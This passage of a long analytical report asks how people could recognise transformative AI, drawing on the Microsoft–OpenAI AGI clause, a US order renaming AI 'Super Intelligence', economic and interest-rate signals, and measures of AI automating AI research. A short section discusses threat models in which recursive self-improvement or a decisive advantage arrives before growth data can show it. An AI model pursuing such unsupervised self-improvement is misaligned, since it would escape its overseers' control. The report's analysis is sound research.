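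Marcus answered Huang by citing a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. They had agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The list made his answer useful because it gave others a way to show that he was wrong, which Huang's statement did not.

### The contract that depended on the word

For several years, a declaration of AGI could have been worth billions of dollars. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement included what became known as the AGI clause. Under this clause, Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI as defined in its Charter.

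This let the company that would gain from declaring AGI make the declaration itself. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement between the two companies that required an expert panel to verify any declaration. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), Microsoft also secured its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, so it had less to lose than before if the panel confirmed a declaration.

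The panel never had to rule on anything. On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced the clause with dates:

| | AGI clause, before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Nobody |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology | At risk once OpenAI declares AGI | Main rights secured until 2032 | Non-exclusive licence until 2032 |
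| Does any payment or right still depend on AGI? | Yes | Yes | No |

Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI will keep sharing its revenue until 2030, subject to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI no longer has to announce AGI, even if it believes it has built it. The AGI clause may not have been the main reason for the new deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the talks began because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract.

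Still, in *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, a person familiar with Microsoft's position said the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear the clause. The label therefore affected a decision, since Microsoft made a concession partly to be rid of the clause. But Microsoft was worried that it could not predict when somebody would declare AGI, which is different from believing that AGI's arrival would change the world.

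Astra would have been an excellent test of the clause, but it came out little more than four months after the clause disappeared. If the panel had still existed, OpenAI would have had to either ask it to verify Astra or explain why its president's opinion was not the company's. Because the clause was gone, Brockman could say "we're there" without triggering anything.

### An order to say "Super Intelligence"

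The American government went further than any company by making a new label compulsory. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints it in full. The order requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They need not change older regulations or contracts.

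Researchers usually reserve the word superintelligence for a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual domain. The order applies it to everything federal law already called artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises the statutory definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A program that recommends films appears to meet this definition, which would make it officially superintelligent under the order even though its code has not changed.

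Trump said he ordered the change because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times report describes the order as an attempt to repair a brand, at a time when 71 per cent of people in one poll wanted stricter controls on AI. IBM seems to have had a similar motive in the 1990s when it denied that Deep Blue used artificial intelligence, although it was avoiding the term because it oversold the technology, whereas Trump thought it undersold it.

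The order had few practical consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) advised companies that it changed no statute, imposed no duties on private parties and carried no penalties. But it reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was already revising its communications, and suggested that companies word their proposals to the government carefully.

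The part of the order that could matter more gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of superintelligence that reflected what the technology can now do. Such a definition might widen or narrow the laws that refer to artificial intelligence. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, but the order doesn't require publication, so the adviser may have delivered one privately. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that on the day the proposal was due, Trump complained about a television presenter who kept saying "artificial" and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and the Democrats won majorities in both houses in November's midterm elections.

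This episode is stronger evidence against premise 3 than the contract is. Trump used the most impressive label available and also said, attributing the view to others, that the technology was bigger than the industrial revolution. Taken literally, that comparison means AI is transformative in Karnofsky's sense. Yet he did not conclude that the government should restrain it, and he has argued that tighter restrictions could hold it back. A leader can thus accept both the label and the comparison and still decline to do what people worried about a missed transition would want. Trump may disagree with them about the risks, or he may not have meant his words literally.

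The measures with more substance did not depend on the label. On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord. Its title includes "Super Intelligence", but its terms cover monitoring of abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, along with internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, whatever they are called. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Officials could enforce that rule without deciding whether the systems were intelligent.

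The order may make transformative AI somewhat harder to recognise later. If every federal document already calls ordinary software superintelligent, an official who reads that a laboratory has built a superintelligence will learn very little from the word.

### Do companies declare AGI to make money?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of thinking machines is largely a way of selling products and raising money, and distracts from the harm existing systems do. On this view, Brockman and Huang were advertising, which is consistent with their companies' commercial interests. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in April 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It charged two and a half times as much per unit of text for Astra as for the previous model. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on.

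A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, though the motive alone doesn't make it false. If OpenAI's president would have said much the same about a weaker model, the likelihood ratio of his statement is close to 1, and listeners should hardly change their minds. Admissions against interest are more informative. If Microsoft had conceded under the old clause that OpenAI had built AGI, despite how much it stood to lose, that would have been strong evidence. ARC Prize's report that Astra had beaten people on efficiency is valuable for a similar reason, since ARC Prize had predicted the opposite and had no model to sell.

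The hype objection is therefore a good reason to discount declarations, but not test results that outsiders obtained. People who dismiss both because a company gains from them are mistaken, since a motive for hype doesn't show that the ability is missing. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, but that has no bearing on whether his argument about generality is sound.

Hype could also delay recognition independently of the AI effect. A public that has heard several premature announcements of AGI may ignore a correct one, though nobody seems to have tested this. People could dismiss the next announcement because such claims tend to come from those who stand to profit from them, without having raised their standard for intelligence or felt that human uniqueness was threatened.

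Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has defended keeping the term AGI up to a point, arguing that a vague term can work well while the thing it describes is far off but fail once it is near. A traveller in Edinburgh can follow signs to London, but she needs a street name when she reaches the suburbs. Suppose, with invented dates, that machines meet the loosest definition of AGI in 2023 and the strictest in 2038. For somebody planning in 1990, these dates are 33 and 48 years away, and both call for much the same response, mostly research. For somebody planning in 2026, the first date is three years in the past and the second is twelve years in the future, and a government that confuses them will either panic or do nothing.

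Irving's argument answers part of the hype objection, because a term that is now useless for announcements may still have been a reasonable name for a research goal in the 1990s, when the people using it had little to sell and their colleagues thought they were cranks. It also explains what happened to the AGI clause. In 2019 OpenAI and Microsoft could put off arguing about what the word meant because the question seemed distant. As that time approached, they first appointed experts to interpret the term, then replaced it with fixed dates, 2030 and 2032.

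## Can the transition be recognised by its economic effects instead?

OpenAI and Microsoft no longer had to define AGI once they had written dates into their contract. Governments could avoid defining it by watching the economy instead. Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects, so people can notice that firms need fewer workers or that output is growing ten times as fast as usual without first settling what intelligence is. A mill owner in 1800 didn't need a theory of heat to see that a steam engine did the work of many horses. If officials can do the same with AI, premise 3 is false, because they aren't judging by the label. Premise 4 is also false if the economic signs arrive early enough.

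Some officials already reason this way. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, quote a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. He expects AI to raise productivity and firms' demand for capital, which would push up the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. He had already raised his estimate of it "modestly because of higher productivity". Neither Barr nor Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, needed a definition of intelligence to reason about AI's effect on interest rates. Warsh draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI will hold down costs and inflation and so leave room for lower rates.

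### Why a declaration of AGI might change nothing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise inflated claims about AI, made the fullest case for looking at effects in *AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI as Normal Technology in May 2025. They think people picture AGI as being like the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, because the bomb exploded, and it affected the war immediately. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect that no level of ability will stand out as the threshold for AGI, and that crossing it will have no immediate effect on the world.

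Their main reason is diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. A capable model is only an invention. Somebody has to build useful products with it, firms have to reorganise and train their staff, and lawmakers have to decide what it may do. In Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are the invention, AI code editors are a product, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adopters. These steps took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, and expect workers to move to tasks that machines can't yet do. On this view, businesses and governments have no reason to do anything differently when a company announces that it has built AGI.

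*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. Most of their disagreement would therefore remain even if they agreed that a system was AGI.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to doubt that effects can serve as an alarm. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at work, which they regard as a description of the world and not of a machine. Whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. No laboratory test can settle that, so they conclude that we can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect. This doesn't worry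 them, because a society that has decades to adapt does not need to recognise the change early. They reject premises 3 and 5 of the argument but come close to accepting premise 4.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Economists have tried to find signs that would appear before growth itself takes off. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a model of runaway growth and proposed several tests of whether it was near. The model has two inputs. One is labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and the other is information capital, such as computers and software, which keeps improving. Growth then depends on how much of the economy's income goes to each:

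growth of output = growth from better technology + (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour)

How capital's and labour's shares change depends on how easily firms can replace people with computers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below one, capital's share shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and the slow growth of labour limits the growth of output. If it is above one, capital's share rises towards 100 per cent. Output then comes almost entirely from capital, part of that output becomes more capital, and each unit of capital keeps getting more productive, so growth accelerates without limit.

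An economic singularity can take a long time to start. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth exploded only after about 70 years. Wages exploded too, because workers received a tiny share of an enormous output, so watching for a collapse in wages would not have revealed the singularity.

Nordhaus used mostly American data up to about 2014. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab now repeats some of his tests every month and has added others, such as electricity generation. The table compares his results with the 1 July 2026 ratings in the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

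| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily substitute capital for labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral on both measures |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | One strong, two mild |
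| Official statistics are missing a rise in productivity | No | Not tracked |

The results have hardly changed in over a decade of rapid progress in AI. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year, was not near. He extended the two positive trends and estimated that it was roughly a century away or more. That calculation assumes that past trends will continue, which people who expect an intelligence explosion deny. The Stanford lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation" and rates two of its twelve indicators strong, four mild and six neutral.

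The two strong ratings do not show that recent AI has changed anything. For each indicator, the lab estimates a trend up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010 and only the usual fluctuations had continued. A recent value above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80 per cent as mild. An indicator that has risen steadily since the 1990s can therefore earn a strong rating just by continuing to rise. The lab chose this rule because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence, and it describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

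The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has also revised its terms. It used to call its project the Takeoff Tracker and defined the subject as explosive growth. The project is now called the Transformation Tracker and looks for a change at least as significant as the industrial revolution in a much shorter time. The lab's rating for real interest rates has moved from neutral in the earlier version to mild. The statistical rules stayed the same, so the better rating presumably reflects new data rather than an easier test.

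In February, Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the lab, claimed that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He thinks firms are moving from investing in AI, which can hold measured productivity down, to a "harvest phase". Five months later, his lab's tracker still showed no break in productivity growth. His claim and the tracker can both be right, because productivity varies a lot from year to year and one very good year may still be within the normal range.

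Even a lasting rise would be hard to interpret at first. Klein (2026) describes the last American productivity boom, which began in the mid-1990s and lasted about eight years. Output per hour grew by 3.6 per cent a year instead of 1.7, and ended up 14 per cent above the earlier trend. Then the old growth rate returned. An AI transition as large as the industrial revolution might look the same in its first few years.

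Definitions based on growth rates avoid the confusion by requiring much faster growth. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, which is far faster than growth in the 1990s. But nobody could apply the definition until the economy had already doubled.

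### What do interest rates show?

Financial markets ought to react sooner, because prices depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are especially useful. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer them more. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

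real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (γ × expected growth of consumption)

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1 per cent and a γ of 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives a rate of 31 per cent. Share prices are harder to interpret, since fast growth might raise them but extinction would make them worthless.

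Real rates have risen but remain far below that level. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He concludes that markets don't expect growth of around 30 per cent a year any time soon, though he thinks it quite possible in the long run. He also says it would be hard to detect whether markets expected 5 per cent growth, which would itself be astonishing for the United States.

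The test is also weak if investors think a transition is possible but unlikely. Suppose they believe there is a 10 per cent chance that, before a 30-year bond matures, AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that the repayment is worthless to them. The bond's price should then fall by about 10 per cent. Spread over 30 years, that raises its yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50 per cent chance would add about 2.3 points. A rate of 2.75 per cent is therefore compatible with investors taking the possibility quite seriously.

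Even investors who saw the transition coming might not move interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that low rates might mean markets are badly underestimating AI. Normally, investors who know better than the market can profit by betting against it, and their bets correct the price. But a bet on transformative AI would tie up their money until they were dead or so rich that the profit mattered little to them. They might sensibly spend more now instead, but a few people spending more would hardly affect the world's interest rates.

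*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors had come to expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction.

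Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it sooner. No single release accounts for the pattern, although leaving out certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. So investors do seem to react to AI progress, but it is unclear what they take it to mean. In a simple model, each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations:

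- AI may mostly enrich people who own shares, while the people whose saving determines bond prices expect to become poorer.
- The rich save more of their income, so gains that go to them may increase the demand for safe assets.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. However, the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

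Andrews and Farboodi report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which built on an earlier version of their own paper, found that yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control but rose after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would fit the idea that investors care about who will get the gains as well as how large they will be.

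Christensen and Rudebusch found no evidence that AI caused the overall rise in real rates since 2020. They added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate over three-day periods around AI news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in these periods, although the natural rate has risen by about 1 point since 2020. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is unexplained. Short periods may miss information that investors absorb slowly, and Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that their sample is small.

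Companies' investment suggests much greater confidence. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings, equipment and other capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this spending makes sense if the firms foresee a possible boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. A finance ministry could therefore find market evidence for nearly any view it already held.

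### Adoption, output and jobs

Estimates of AI use depend on who is surveyed. In the Census Bureau's survey, which kept its question unchanged, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months in 2025 and 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would be using it in a little under five years. Workers report more use than firms do, probably because many work for large companies and some use AI without being told to. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that the share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 31 to 41 per cent in the year to November 2025. But only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used it every day. Adoption rates also don't measure how much firms use AI, since a firm whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot to tidy an email and a firm that has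 handed most of its programming to AI both count as users.

The effects should appear first in programming. In September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang reported that AI tools had increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but releases of finished software had risen by only 30 per cent and downloads hadn't risen correspondingly. This looks very much like the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Writing code was one step among several, and making it faster didn't give people more time or reason to try new programs. Whether the transition seems to have begun therefore depends on whether one counts code or downloads, though both are honest measures.

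The data on jobs are more worrying but also more disputed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers overall. AI may be taking over routine tasks that beginners used to do, while experienced workers keep their tasks because they know things that are harder to learn from text.

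The rival explanation is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic, then cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Firms that are cutting back usually stop hiring beginners first, and many of the exposed jobs are in software. In the first version of their study, a year earlier, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found a 13 per cent gap even after allowing for shocks that affect a whole firm. That weakens the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a firm short of money may cut software projects more than other work. A gap that kept growing after hiring had otherwise recovered would be better evidence that AI is responsible.

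### How late do people see economic effects?

Even when the effects are large, official statistics take time to show them. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, announced on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. It took twenty months to announce the end of the 2001 recession. First estimates can also be badly wrong. The government's first figure for the last quarter of 2008 showed output shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent, and later revisions more than doubled that rate.

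Productivity is especially sensitive to revisions because it is output divided by hours worked. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there had been 911,000 fewer jobs that March than its monthly figures had shown, a difference of about 0.6 per cent. If the estimate of output stays the same and estimated hours fall in proportion to jobs, a revision of that size raises measured productivity growth from 2 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. Revisions can therefore make a boom appear in the data, or disappear from it, months after the work was done.

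Policymakers can act despite these delays. The Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2007, and Congress passed a stimulus in February 2008, long before the recession was officially declared. They could act on incomplete data because they had seen recessions before and knew roughly what to do. Nobody has seen an AI transition, so officials might wait for stronger evidence.

People took far longer to recognise the industrial revolution. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine went into commercial use. He explained the gains from dividing the work of making pins, but did not foresee that machines and coal would soon transform the economy. Steam engines appear in the book mainly in a story about a boy who tied a string to a valve so he could play. A few writers used "industrial revolution" in the first half of the nineteenth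 century, but the phrase became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published in 1884.

Measuring it took another century. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person grew by about 1.6 per cent a year in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later recalculated the growth of industry and the wider economy, giving less weight to exceptional trades such as cotton. Crafts's figure for the same decades was about 0.5 per cent. At that rate, a person would be only about 16 per cent richer after thirty years, and a run of bad harvests could hide the gain. Even total output, which also rose with the population, grew by less than 3 per cent a year, so a repeat of the industrial revolution at its original speed would not meet any of the growth tests described above.

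People were slow to notice the change partly because it happened slowly. Smith had no national accounts, and in 1776 there wasn't yet much growth to observe. If output grew by 20 per cent a year today, the quarterly figures would show it even if the first estimates were off by several points. So although the comparison is good evidence that people can live through a transformation without seeing it in their incomes, it gives little reason to think they could miss one that took five years.

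### Could the decisive events come before the growth?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI, made a different argument against using GDP to judge how close transformative AI is in a 2020 essay. People who want to influence the outcome need to act before the point of no return, after which they have little influence, and that point could come before growth speeds up. A company might use AI to improve its own AI, or a government might gain a decisive military advantage, while the rest of the economy carried on much as before. Even accurate, up-to-date growth figures could then show the change too late for people to do much about it.

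The atomic bomb, which Narayanan and Kapoor contrast with AGI, supports him. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over several years, when American output was over $200 billion a year. Nobody could have detected the project by studying the growth rate, and the bomb's effect on world politics did not come from making any country richer.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that Kokotajlo confuses a system's capability, which is its skill at solving problems, with its power, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They expect businesses to keep AI under supervision because unsupervised systems make expensive mistakes, and they want regulation to reinforce this. If they are right, a very capable system in a laboratory can't do anything decisive until people choose to give it access to the outside world, and those choices take time and leave evidence.

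AI as Normal Technology makes one exception, for AI systems speeding up AI research. It concedes that it might be wrong about this, and that the effects could be sudden even if most of the economy changed slowly. It therefore considers early-warning systems for such a speed-up important, and points out that no definition of AGI would provide one.

Late economic data matter more for some decisions than for others. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can adjust workforce policy in response to observed changes in jobs and productivity, but should base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do. According to Karger and colleagues, experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, which a government can still expand after unemployment starts to rise. For these purposes, economic effects are an adequate guide and premise 4 is false. But a government that wants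 to secure a laboratory's most dangerous model before somebody steals it can't wait for quarterly figures. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s, even yearly assessments of AI will be too slow. They recommend following several indicators in real time, starting with how much of their own research the leading laboratories have automated.

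## Would a rapid transition be visible in AI research itself?

AI companies use their own models before anyone else does, so AI may change their research before it changes other people's work. If outsiders could see this happening, they would have an earlier sign of the transition than economic growth or employment, and that would count against premise 4. The pace of the research is also relevant to premise 5, which concerns the speed of the transition.

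In a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would see warning signs beforehand, such as machines taking over increasingly high-level jobs. But he thought the event that set off the singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it.

### Why research could change before the economy

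The case for watching AI research rests on the order in which people get to use a new model:

1. A company finishes training the model and lets its own researchers use it, often months before the public can.
2. The researchers use it to write software and run experiments. They need no customers or regulators for this, and a computer can often check the results.
3. They build what they learn into the next model, which may speed up the following round of research.
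4. Only after the release does the model begin its slow spread through the rest of the economy.

By the time official statistics record other firms' use of a model, its developer may have trained several successors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were behind a recent speed-up at Anthropic. Anthropic finished training all three between July and October 2026.

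Faster AI research need not transform the economy, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI systems could become extremely good at making AI software more efficient, and perhaps at mathematics and other work that is easy to check, while improving slowly at everything else. Anyone who expected an industrial revolution to follow would then be wrong. Or they might only be early, because a narrow system could discover, say, a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost any job.

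*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop where some participants regarded the use of AI for research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The workshop nonetheless concluded that automated AI research could be a source of major strategic surprise. The "mundane" view sounds like the AI effect, but a version of it is sensible, since compilers and search engines also made researchers faster without setting off runaway progress. Whether AI is different depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

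### When would the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues show why Good's intelligence explosion would not follow automatically from machines that can design better machines. Improvements usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each new model has to help enough to make up for the extra difficulty. If it helps more than enough, progress keeps speeding up even when the company adds no people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it multiplies three quantities:

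return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by two thirds each year, which means efficiency has tripled each year. The staff and chips used for research have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Companies have therefore had to double their research effort with each doubling of efficiency to keep improving at the same pace.

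Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. On past data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles the company's research effort, which requires an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At that rate, an extra 4.5 points would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it, and without more people or chips, each round would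 be slower than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which strengthens their conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year, rather than threefold. With that rate and the rest of the formula unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and on the engineers' figures the feedback would already sustain itself.

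An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose that training a model requires two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it may fill many baskets on the first day and very few on the second, so its early success would be a poor guide to how much it could eventually pick.

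METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tested AI agents on a task where people had already found the easy improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the task, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. After interviewing two of the most active contributors, METR estimated that each further speed-up of one per cent took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then had six AI models start from a highly optimised version and spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a speed-up of about 4 per cent. The models made only small contributions. METR published this in July 2026, so it doesn't show what Anthropic's unreleased models could do a few months later.

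### What do the published measures count?

METR is better known for measuring time horizons. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. In METR's January 2026 figures, the time horizon was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later.

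By spring 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview precisely, so it could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers values above that unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's description of the model as "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. Anyone who saw the published figures stop rising there could have concluded that the models had stopped improving, when the test had reached its limit.

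A time horizon measures neither intelligence nor impact. A pocket calculator would have a very long one for long division, and a model's horizon would be the same if nobody ever used it. A horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for two days, since it fails half the tasks of that length and most jobs include work that is hard to grade.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so the ceiling of any one test affects it less. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and compares this to a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Both accelerations came before AI was much help to researchers, and Epoch AI links them to new training methods and to models that reason before they answer. An acceleration alone therefore doesn't show that AI is improving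 itself.

The index is also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent rate of about 15 points a year, that range covers more than five months of progress. The choice of scale also affects how sudden progress looks. A steady gain of 15 points a year appears as a straight line, while a time horizon that doubles every few months appears as a steepening curve, though both describe much the same models.

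Neither measure directly shows how much AI is speeding up research inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing the share of research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure of AI's share, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

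By this measure, Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent, and worked fully autonomously in none. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models for the rating.

The index measures the share of work that Claude leads, not the speed of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The share could also rise because staff handed over easy tasks that had never delayed anyone. But Claude might also speed up work it doesn't lead, which the 26 per cent excludes.

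OpenAI has published a different kind of sign, a chart of how much its median researcher spends on AI each day. As Willison describes it, the figure was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a sudden increase in internal spending can show outsiders that a company has a much better model before it says so, but only if they see the figures in time. In this case, Willison wrote about the chart three days after OpenAI released the model.

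### Did progress at Anthropic double?

The best evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and let them interview its staff. The Bot Mutiny blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took eleven weeks and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

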